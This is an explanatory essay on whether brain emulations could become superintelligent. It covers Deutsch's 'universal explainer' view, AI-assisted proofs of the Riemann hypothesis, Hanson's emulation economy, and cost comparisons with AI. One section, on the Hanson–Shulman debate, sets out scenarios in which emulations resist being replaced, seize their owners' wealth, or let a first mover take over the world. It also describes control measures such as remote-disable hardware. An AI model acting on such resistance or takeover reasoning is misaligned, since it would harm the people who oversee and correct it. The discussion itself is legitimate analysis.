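Hanson argued in 1998 that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels of cognition at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. He kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but said that a more level-headed view like Hanson's seemed increasingly plausible to him. Some people go further and hold that a human mind could understand anything, given enough time.

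However, understanding an idea is much easier than discovering it. Thousands of students learn general relativity every year, but hardly any of them could have invented it. Even if Hanson is right that humans could follow a better mind's explanations, an emulation might still be unable to make that mind's discoveries.

The other reply is that culture itself depends on the brain. Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, surrounded by speech and more recently by books, and have made little use of either. Humans can benefit from a library because they have a capacity for language that dogs lack. A better mind might likewise have a capacity that humans lack, and humans would not gain it by having more time, just as dogs would not learn grammar if given more time.

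This capacity might be a larger working memory or dedicated machinery for particular subjects. Human working memory holds only about four or five items at once, and people have great difficulty learning a category whose definition combines even three or four logical conditions. Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might grasp at a glance relationships that humans have to work through laboriously. He also points out that vision feels effortless, despite the enormous computation involved, because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. A mind with similar machinery for engineering or programming might find those subjects as easy as we find recognising a face.

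Both suggestions are plausible, but in each case the human has a slow alternative. Paper makes up for some of the limits of working memory, and people already write programs without a specialised part of the brain for it. A fast enough emulation might therefore keep up with the better mind on many tasks, much as the emulation with amusia could name the tune. It would fall behind on problems that a thinker has to hold in mind as a whole before knowing what to write down. Nobody has shown how common such problems are. Bostrom notes that people have little reason to list tasks that no person or organisation can perform, and that we may be unable even to conceive of some of them.

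In his 1998 reply to Hanson, Vinge also describes a less alien kind of superhuman. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human mind, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition, because a vast amount of unconscious processing would sort and connect information and pass on the results. An emulation could supply the conscious part. Running it faster would produce the same hunches sooner, but to get better hunches, someone would have to build the unconscious processing too.

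## The view that a human mind can understand anything given time

The physicist David Deutsch denies that strong superhumanity is possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand any explanation that any mind could. If he is right, minds can differ in speed, memory and knowledge but not in what they can eventually understand, so a slow mind with enough time and paper could understand anything a fast one does.

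*David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes the passage most relevant to Vinge's dog. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if the brain lacks speed or memory, people can make up for that with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it lacks something that no machine could supply, part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

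### Universal computers and universal explainers

A computer is universal if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Surprisingly simple machines meet this standard. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), the science-fiction writer gives the example of his 1988 Amiga. He says it could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar is true of minds. He thinks that if billion-year-old aliens arrived, then with patience and "a very large notebook" we could understand whatever they told us.

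Deutsch's claim that a human mind can understand anything goes further than saying the brain can run any program, because a computer can run a program without understanding anything. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software. He argues that the brain is a universal computer, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people could extend both with whatever technology a faster rival used. He applies the same reasoning to somebody born without the part of the brain that produces mathematical insight. That part would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so a device that computed the right signals could do its job. This is in effect a reply to Bostrom's argument from amusia, because it treats a missing ability as only a missing program.

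The software half is more speculative. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain things arrived in humans in a single jump. In his view, a mind either can create explanations in general or it can't, unlike a chatbot's ability to imitate people, which comes in degrees. He holds this tentatively, saying only that he knows of no plausible argument for levels in between. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human intellect if somebody rewrote it neuron by neuron, though he thinks this would be highly immoral.

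Deutsch accounts for most differences between people in the same way. Patel asked whether the fifth or more of American adults who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, if they wanted to and first absorbed a good deal of the surrounding culture. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replied that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. That is possible, but he had no evidence for it, and it is the weakest part of his case. His main claim could be true without it, since people born with unequal speed and memory might still be able to understand the same things.

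### What follows for emulations

If Deutsch is right, no superintelligence could be more than a fast emulation with ample memory. A machine of another design might run faster or know more, but the emulation could eventually understand any idea the machine had. The emulation would also have some chance, however small, of solving any soluble problem, so extra time would never be completely useless. The builders could worry less about whom to scan, although they would still want somebody curious. Deutsch mentions a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study, and a copy of that man could run for a million years without learning it.

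Deutsch's reliance on add-on devices weakens this conclusion. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog critique, objects that radically augmenting a human would create a different kind of intelligence, and so could not show that the human kind was already universal. This matters for emulations because builders who did not understand how an emulation thinks could add speed and storage but not a module for mathematical insight. Bostrom expects that sort of addition to produce a quality superintelligence. If human minds need new modules to reach some ideas, speed and memory are not enough to reach them.

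In replying to Rees, Deutsch also infers too quickly that what people cannot understand has no explanation. A different kind of mind might be able to use an explanation that people cannot, with nothing supernatural involved. Deutsch could answer that such a mind must be running some program, which a person could work through on paper. But doing so would give the person no more understanding than Bostrom's poodles have. One participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* imagines teaching Boolean logic to his kindergarten-age self. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols, but he would not know why he was doing it, and he could not work out a rule again if he forgot it.

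Another participant objects that Deutsch never equates computing with understanding. This is fair, but it means that the theory of universal computers supports his claim about explanation only by analogy. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his belief that all interesting problems are soluble. He argues that anyone who asserts a limit should explain why it exists, as mathematicians did when they proved that some propositions are undecidable. Even a limit of that kind might do little harm, because if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties. His demand for an explanation is reasonable when somebody claims to have found a particular limit. But it does not show that there are no limits, and people incapable of having an idea might never notice that it was missing.

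### Usable time

Deutsch accepts that many problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve, such as the travelling-salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. He sets such cases aside because they concern time and memory, and his claim is about what a mind could understand in principle. But anyone deciding whether an emulation would be superintelligent has to consider limits on time and memory.

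Suppose a planner must decide which of n projects to fund. The projects affect one another, and the only way to find the best combination is to try them all. Each project is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, and every extra project doubles the work. At one combination a second, a person who never slept could deal with 24 projects within a year. An emulation running at a million times human speed could deal with 44. In general, a speed factor of s adds

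log₂ s

projects, and log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20. A million copies that divided the combinations among themselves would gain the same 20. With 100 projects, the fast emulation would need about 40 million billion years, which is nearly three million times the age of the universe.

A better method can help far more than speed. If somebody discovered how to find the answer in n³ steps, 100 projects would take a million steps, and she could finish in under twelve days at ordinary human speed. Deutsch would say that the emulation could discover the method too, and perhaps it could, but looking for an idea may itself be a search that grows in the same way. A discovery might require ten correct choices in a row. An ordinary researcher might see ten promising options at each stage, while a better one sees immediately that seven of them are hopeless. Both could find the idea in principle, but the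 first has ten billion paths to explore and the second has 59,049, so the ordinary researcher would have to run about 170,000 times faster to keep up. If the discovery required twenty choices, she would have to run about 29 billion times faster.

A reader's comment below *Interview with Greg Egan* makes a similar point about chess programs. Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware, enough to score roughly ten points for every one Chessmaster scored. The difference was in the software, so on Deutsch's view a mind could gain an equivalent advantage by learning. Nobody knows how much of a great scientist's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing can be learned.

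### Holding a problem in mind

Another of Egan's readers objects that to understand a complex relationship, a mind must model its parts at the same time. A faster emulation would still hold only the usual four or five items in mind at once, though it would process them faster.

The usual reply is that people can write things down. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Few people can multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper. Software helps further by searching and rearranging the notes.

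Notes are most useful when a problem divides into parts small enough to think about separately. If a lamp is controlled by some group of four switches out of forty, a person can examine one group at a time. There are 91,390 groups, which would take 63 days at a minute each, or nine minutes for an emulation running at 10,000×. But if the lamp lights whenever an odd number of the forty switches are on, knowing the positions of thirty-nine reveals nothing about whether it is lit, because the last switch can always reverse the result. A person who kept studying groups of four would then make no progress at any speed. Someone who thought to count the switches that are on would soon find the rule, which fits easily into human working memory.

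The lamp example supports Deutsch's view to some extent, since the right concept can reduce forty things to one. A mind with a larger working memory might have noticed the pattern without thinking of counting, but the slower mind could reach the same understanding. His view is doubtful only if some explanations have many interdependent parts and no shorter form. A person could check every line of such an explanation and still never see why it was true. Nobody has produced a clear example, though it is hard to know what one would look like to us.

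### Following proofs made by AI

The nearest thing to a test comes from mathematics, where AI systems have recently solved problems that people had failed to solve for generations. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), but no human had read it through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

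Mathematicians began working on the reasons at once. Within two days Rubinstein (2026) had posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page guide written with the help of several AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, which it does not prove. On 2 December Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves a crucial arithmetical bound unproved. People can already follow much of the argument's structure, but neither account yet explains its hardest part.

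Some of the difficulty is probably bad writing. Alpöge himself expects most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao complains that AI-written proofs in general often dwell on trivialities and hurry past the most original steps, though in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) he expects their exposition to improve considerably. The neuroscientist Tony Zador thinks the Riemann proof resembles the way the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching much further than a person could. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he adds that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in it. That would fit Deutsch's view, because the machine's advantage would lie mostly in speed and memory, but Zador is not a mathematician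 and bases the comparison on an automated analysis.

An earlier AI result was easier to understand. The Jacobian conjecture implied that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. The AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample, a formula in three variables that sends three different points to the same place. Anyone can check it with some algebra, but it seemed miraculous because 1,329 coefficients all had to equal zero. Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Tao's blog What's new, puts it in simpler terms. The three points correspond to the three ways of splitting a cubic polynomial into a linear factor and a quadratic one. Tao can verify one of the steps by calculation, but he still has no explanation of why it works that he finds completely satisfying.

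The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. Even if they are right, two weeks is too short to show that people cannot get insight from this one. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the proof's ideas to take years. Even if mathematicians come to understand the proof, it draws heavily on the past fifty years of human number theory, and a mind far above ours might produce something much stranger. If they fail, Deutsch can always say that they need more time.

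A fast emulation would at least have more time than a human. Landymore puts the written version of the Riemann proof at 60,000 pages, which would take a number theorist more than sixteen years to read at ten pages a day. An emulation of her running at 10,000× human speed would finish in about fourteen hours. It could then reread the proof, which often helps a reader begin to understand it.

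## The view that many emulations would form an economy, not one great mind

Hanson, an economist, is less interested in how clever one emulation could be than in what would happen once employers could have as many as they wanted. He expects emulations to take over nearly all paid work while remaining separate people. His fullest account is *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for emulation. In a 2023 talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, he still thought such an age could begin in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade.

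### Why wages would fall

Hanson explained the basic mechanism in 1994 with the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start with nothing. He thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. If lawyers earn enough, the copy doesn't need a gift, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

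Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage a little. Copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest level that any capable emulated lawyer would accept for her copies. Other lawyers cannot protect their pay by refusing to be copied, since the few who are willing can fill every vacancy. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but many of the old ones would be out of work and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of one woman.

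Hanson estimates that once builders had scanned about 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, competition would push almost all wages down to at most about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. Suppose human lawyers earn $100,000 a year and the hardware to run an emulated lawyer rents for $5,000. The emulated lawyer would then earn no more than about $20,000. If the hardware later fell to $500, she would earn no more than about $2,000. A human could not live on that, but she could, because a virtual house costs little and she would never be hungry or ill.

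Machines have usually raised wages. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson notes that mass-produced cars hurt saddle makers but raised the pay of designers, whose work became more valuable as more cars were sold. People gained because there were always important tasks that machines could not do. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at almost everything, so they could take over a wide range of jobs at about the same time. Most humans would then have to live on investments, which Hanson advised people in 1994 to diversify.

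An employer who can have any number of copies of the best lawyer has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", his word for all the copies of one original person. A firm would train one member of a clan intensively and then copy her, which spreads the training cost over thousands of workers. "Spurs", copies made at the start of a working day and retired or deleted by its end, would do most of the work. He thinks this would cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the clan would lose whatever the spurs might have learned.

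Most people would not agree to live like this. Hanson answers that investors would seek out the few who would, and that their copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. These people would value even a hard life, and would think of a deleted spur much as others think of a party they were too drunk to remember. He concedes that strong global regulation of copying could prevent this, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

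### Why growth would speed up

Factories can make machines but not workers, which limits how fast a modern economy can grow. In a textbook model where two-thirds of income goes to labour, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 per cent, while doubling both doubles output. A factory that makes hardware for emulations is in effect making workers, so machines and labour could grow together as fast as factories could build more factories.

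This is Hanson's main reason for expecting the economy to double every few weeks, roughly the time he thinks today's factories would need to produce their own mass in new equipment. He does not think running minds faster would add much. He assumes that hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so one emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would cost about as much as a thousand running at human speed.

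The IEEE Spectrum article supports the forecast with past growth rates. By Hanson's estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since industry took hold. Another jump of similar size would make growth 60 to 250 times faster. By these figures, the economy would then double every three weeks to three months, though Hanson writes "a week to a month". Even at one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

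Two past transitions are not much to extrapolate from. The factory estimate is more informative, but the mines, power stations and chip plants that supply the factories would have to double just as quickly. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still found the reasoning in *The Age of Em* not rigorous enough. He thought the monthly doubling was its craziest claim. The rest of Hanson's picture would still hold if the economy doubled every two years instead, since wages would fall wherever copies were cheap and plentiful.

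### Whether the first builder would take over

The first group to build an emulation might leave no competitors, and then a competitive economy would not form. Hanson debated this possibility with Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a machine intelligence that improves itself extremely quickly.

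In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson imagines dozens of groups joining the race once a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail, but when one succeeds, its rivals attract much more funding. He doubts that the leader could be much more than a year ahead, because there are few different ways to emulate a brain. The winner must then make its emulation cheaper through thousands of small improvements, which tend to leak. The revenue is irresistible, so it starts selling as soon as it can undercut human wages. Hanson allows that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but no more.

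His historical example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better ones, and he saw where computing was going long before most people, but he lost most of his funding within a few years. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse does not make its user much better at inventing the next mouse, and that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. An emulation project comes closer to that condition because its product can work as a researcher.

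Shulman built his case on this. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", he lets s be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in researcher-years. The project has h units of hardware, and each unit can run e emulated researchers. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where e depends on s because better designs let more researchers run on the same machine. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes the intervals a tenth as long. If e rises with the square of s, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is an explosion. But if e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 40 per cent longer than the last, however much hardware the project has.

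Shulman expected a government to give its project a large share of the nation's server farms, enough to run millions of copies of the best engineers. That would produce a burst of progress, because thousands of human researchers would have been making progress until then. Whether the burst lasted would depend on how e changed with s, which nobody has measured.

Hanson objected that Shulman was confusing wealth with an advantage in research. A firm that uses its own emulations for research gives up the rent it could have charged for them, so their labour is not really cheap. Yudkowsky answered that the firm would still get researchers for less than everyone else paid. James Miller, another participant, pointed out that a trailing firm with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

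Hanson and Miller are right if the trailing firm can rent emulated researchers on the open market. But as long as the leader keeps its emulations to itself, the trailing firm cannot buy one, however much it borrows. The argument therefore depends on how long a firm or government would refuse to sell its emulations and could keep them from leaking. Hanson thought competition would make that time short, but Shulman thought no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

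They also disagreed about whether copies would keep cooperating. Shulman proposed copying a few loyal experts and regularly restoring them from saved files so that their loyalties could not change. Hanson replied, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Twins can fight despite sharing genes and an upbringing, but an emulation and its copy would also share every memory from before the copying. Nobody knows how well they would get along, or for how long.

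In a later post, Shulman used Hanson's own picture of an emulation economy to argue against him. He imagined millions of programmers in a Google server farm, all copied from Alice. A new programming language makes their skills worthless, and the owners want the hardware for copies of Bob. If the Alices resist, they and other threatened emulations may seize the owners' wealth. If they accept being replaced, somebody must have very powerful ways of controlling emulations, and a government could use the same methods to take over the world.

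Hanson answered that people in poor societies have often accepted early death and vast inequality without totalitarian rule. He suggested hardware that owners could disable remotely, staggered replacement so that the Alices would not all face eviction at once, and perhaps a cheap, slow retirement in virtual reality. His reply weakens the dilemma, since a thousand landlords who can each evict their own tenants are not a world government. But it doesn't rule out one government taking control of the landlords.

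### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) extended the argument about loyalty. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He did not think this would require an unusual psychology. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third believed or leaned toward believing that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Someone with that view might not much mind being deleted if a nearly identical copy remained.

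A group of emulations whose members accept deletion would be more productive. It could save a worker's mind when she was sharpest, after a good night's sleep, and start a fresh copy from it for each short task. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold. The group could also test teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best graduate. When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even a modest advantage is decisive, because a lineage that produces 10 per cent more can offer 10 per cent more rent, which its rivals can't afford.

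Shulman named two other pressures. First, an improved worker would be extremely tempting to pirate, and a group with shared values could refrain from making too many copies without needing courts to enforce its patents. Second, groups would differ in their willingness to fight. A surprise attack might destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. Self-interested people would find that appalling, while a superorganism could regard it as routine deletion on a larger scale and use captured resources to make up the loss.

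Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of these gains without shared values. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would get certain resources and would end when it could no longer cover its expenses. The spurs in *The Age of Em* work roughly this way. They give the economy much of the productivity that Shulman attributed to self-sacrifice, and they require only that a worker accept the terms or be unable to escape them.

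The contracts are a less complete answer to piracy. Hanson says that emulations would need enforceable property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other people's copies, and that extending those rights to dealings within a clan would take little extra effort. That is reasonable if the courts work, but Shulman's point was that superorganisms would have an advantage where courts don't work. Hanson also expects emulations to dread the destruction of war even if they do not fear death. Losing nine-tenths of its hardware would ruin most groups, whatever their members thought about dying, so Shulman's example works only if the victor can also rebuild quickly and no third party is waiting to attack.

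Hanson's better argument is that keeping copies' values the same could make them worse at their jobs. Restoring a copy from an old file keeps its values from drifting by erasing everything it has learned since. Shulman allowed for saving new files after each period of training, but copies trained for different jobs would then diverge, and there may be no way to merge them again. A clan that insisted on a single version would have to use the one that was best on average, which might be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Hanson, who sees "no coordinate-by-values free lunch", adds that values in species and human organisations are more uniform on small scales than on large ones.

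He conceded that many workers in one trade would probably be copies of the same highly trained emulation, and that they would coordinate somewhat better as a result. So both men expect groups of copies to cooperate unusually well, but they disagree about how large such groups could grow. In his review, Caplan expected employers to copy the most docile people, which would make Hanson's evictions more peaceful but would also give an ambitious government very obedient emulations.

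Shulman thought superorganisms could eventually combine into a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Mixed teams of inspectors, with members copied from each side, would check that everyone kept to a treaty and would then revert to their saved files so that they could not carry secrets home. This would enforce the agreement without fusing the parties into one mind. Bostrom notes in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton could contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

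### When a group counts as one intellect

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence only by its joint performance, while Shulman defines a superorganism only by its shared aims, so a group can be either one without being the other. A million copies of a mathematician might all want to prove the same theorem, but if they cannot tell one another what they have tried, they will mostly repeat the same mistakes. In a prediction market, by contrast, the traders may only want to make money, yet the price combines what they know into a single estimate. Hanson expects emulations to make heavy use of such markets.

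A group can therefore perform well together without shared goals, and having them doesn't guarantee that it will. But performance alone is too weak a test for "an intellect", because any sufficiently productive collection of strangers would pass. An intellect can also take up a problem as a whole, put much of its ability into solving it, and act on the answer. Shared goals, wages or orders can each give a group this common direction. On this test, a group is one superintelligence if it has common direction and greatly outperforms individual humans in virtually all domains.

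An aircraft manufacturer's board can direct thousands of engineers to work together on a new airliner during office hours, even though most of them would rather be doing something else. The result is far beyond what any one person could design, but the company is good at little besides aircraft. Humanity as a whole has a much wider range of abilities, having produced every vaccine and every symphony, but nobody can assign it a task.

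Hanson's emulation economy might soon outperform today's civilisation by enough to meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, yet still have no more common direction than the present world economy. Hanson could then describe this world as a society, and Bostrom could describe it as a superintelligence, without disagreeing about what happened in it.

A clan of copies would probably be more united in its goals than any firm. Hanson expects members to trust one another more than identical twins do, and to borrow money, bargain and take part in politics as a unit. He thinks other emulations would need strong policies against clan nepotism. It is less certain that a clan would have a wide range of abilities. Copies of one lawyer have the same education and the same blind spots, and Hanson expects the best work teams to combine different ways of thinking, which would usually mean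 hiring from several clans. If he is right, the emulations with the most closely shared goals would not form the best teams. A clan could employ outsiders, but it would then rely on wages and contracts like any other firm.

In a speculative essay on whether AI systems will merge into a "supermind", the blogger Beren (2026) compares minds to cells. The cells of a body are far more specialised than bacteria, but they can no longer live and reproduce on their own. Minds would likewise become parts of a larger mind when they no longer controlled their own resources, goals or learning. By that standard, an aircraft engineer is plainly a separate individual, while a spur with no property and eight hours to live is much closer to a cell.

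Beren does not think competition alone must produce a supermind. A successful predator uses up its prey, and the survivors evolve defences, so its success creates openings for others. Stronger selection can also make a mixed population more stable. This would change if one mind could do everything its rivals could, because it could create its own specialist for every job and would gain nothing from leaving the rivals independent. Copies of a single human mind would find that hard. To absorb Hanson's economy, the lawyer's clan would have to train some of its members to be better engineers than the copies of the best engineer.

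## The view that emulations would come too late and cost too much

People who expect other machines to reach superintelligence before emulations do doubt that anyone would then pay for an emulation. Hanson's emulated lawyer finds work because nothing else can do her job as cheaply. If an ordinary AI system already drafted contracts for a few cents a page, her copies would have few clients.

The fullest recent case for this view is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo that a writer using the name djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. It argues that human-level AI will almost certainly come before emulation, that emulating a person would take between roughly six months and well over a year even with such AI's help, and that emulations could never compete with AI on price. The memo relies on a long series of rough calculations, and djbinder says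 the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices that contain them. Most of the calculations are right, and the mistakes do little to weaken the argument.

### Which would come first

The memo takes its dates for emulation from *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the doctor who led the 2025 report on the field. He expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, and of a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic, and they depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fish larva's. His error bars for the human brain extend to ten times the cost and a further 20 to 50 years, which could delay it to the 2090s.

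Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because its builders would have to combine data from many brains. It would have nobody's memories or professional training, so a law firm, for example, would have to train it in law before using it.

Forecasts for AI are much earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date of 2040 for full automation, with about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

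Even Erdil's median of 2040 is several years before Schons's optimistic date. But it leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives later, so his forecast does not rule out emulation coming first. That would require AI to be late and emulation to be roughly on time, but slow progress in AI would probably also slow the neuroscience that depends on it.

If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AI will replace top researchers before anyone has properly emulated an insect. Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval fish is three to eight years away. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Eon Systems showed a replica of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons controlling a simulated body. The simulated fly walks and grooms itself but cannot form memories. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that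 a Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain plans to spend five years just collecting data.

Expected dates for emulation have changed little. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought a human emulation was possible before mid-century if technological trends continued and funding was sufficient. Sandberg (2014) estimated the date statistically in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, and *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives his median date as 2064.

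Older surveys mainly show how much opinion depended on who was asked. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Emulation got 46 per cent among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 0 per cent among the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

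The order of arrival also reflects funding. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and djbinder puts their funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. Funding on AI's scale would bring emulation sooner, but djbinder doubts anyone will provide it before human-level AI arrives.

### How long it would take with AI's help

Suppose human-level AI arrived tomorrow and somebody put it to work on emulation. It could plan experiments, write the software and trace neurons through the images, but it would still have to wait for the biology. The memo divides the remaining work into three stages:

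1. Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature, and researchers would want at least two batches.
2. Scanning a mouse's brain, emulating it and comparing its behaviour with a real mouse's would take 2 to 4 months.
3. Preparing and scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

Each stage depends on the one before, so their durations add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's "roughly 6 months" is slightly below the sum of its own most optimistic figures. A failure at any stage would add time. Scanning also destroys the brain, so researchers who later discovered that they had missed an important molecule could not scan the same brain again.

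The scanning estimate assumes expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak tissue in a gel that swells it to sixteen or more times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then pick out structures that would otherwise need an electron microscope. The best published version of the method takes 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one microscope would need

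1,200,000 × 1,000 × 6.5 hours ≈ 890,000 years

Another kind of microscope works 56 times faster, but does not yet resolve enough detail. If engineers could combine its speed with the better method's resolution, the total would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, so 16,000 microscopes could scan a brain in a year and 96,000 could do it in two months. Manufacturers currently make a few hundred research microscopes of these types a year, so somebody would have to build many factories, either beforehand or during the earlier stages.

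The memo's estimate of about $4 billion for 16,000 microscopes at today's prices depends on a microscope that nobody has built. Electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years and cost something like $100 billion. Schons reaches a similar figure by extrapolating from a mouse's wiring diagram to a first human one at current equipment prices. His estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a whole emulation therefore depends on costs falling a good deal.

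Two figures in the memo's appendix on scanning are wrong, one by a factor of about a thousand and the other by a factor of more than ten. In the appendix, a cubic millimetre of brain swells into a four-litre block 16 centimetres across, so the laboratory would have to hold 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel at a time. The block would actually be 16 millimetres across, with a volume of about four millilitres, and the gel would total about 27 litres. The appendix also allows 6.5 hours to image each cubic millimetre, but that is the time needed for a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Even the faster microscope would need nearly five days to image a whole one. Neither mistake affects the number of microscopes, because djbinder calculated that separately.

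### The price of an hour's thought

One emulation would occupy an estimated 20,000 of the chips that now run large AI models. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If the emulation ran at one to five times human speed on those chips, each hour of human-equivalent thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulation of one would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

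The emulation compares even less well with AI. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Using a model to write a 2,000-word memo costs a few cents, while the emulation might take several hours, which makes it about a million times more expensive. This price gap is decisive only if AI can do everything the emulation can, which djbinder assumes it will by then. A professional who spent three hours on the memo would charge $600, about ten thousand times the model's price, and employers still hire professionals for work that the model doesn't do well enough.

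The estimate may also be far too high. Copying the brain's machinery probably takes much more computing than doing the brain's job. The memo cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) would be enough for the job, which is roughly a thousandth of what djbinder allows for an emulation. If an emulation needed a thousandth of the hardware, the comparison would change as follows:

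| | Memo's estimate | With a thousandth of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running one emulation for an hour | $40,000 | $40 |
| Cost per hour of human-equivalent thought, at 1× to 5× | $8,000–40,000 | $8–40 |
| Cost relative to a $200-an-hour professional | 40 to 200 times as much | 1/25 to 1/5 as much |
| AI models the same chips could run | 1,250–2,500 | 1–3 |

An emulation would then be much cheaper than a professional, and wages could begin to fall as Hanson describes. Writing the memo with an emulation would still cost about a thousand times as much as writing it with the AI model.

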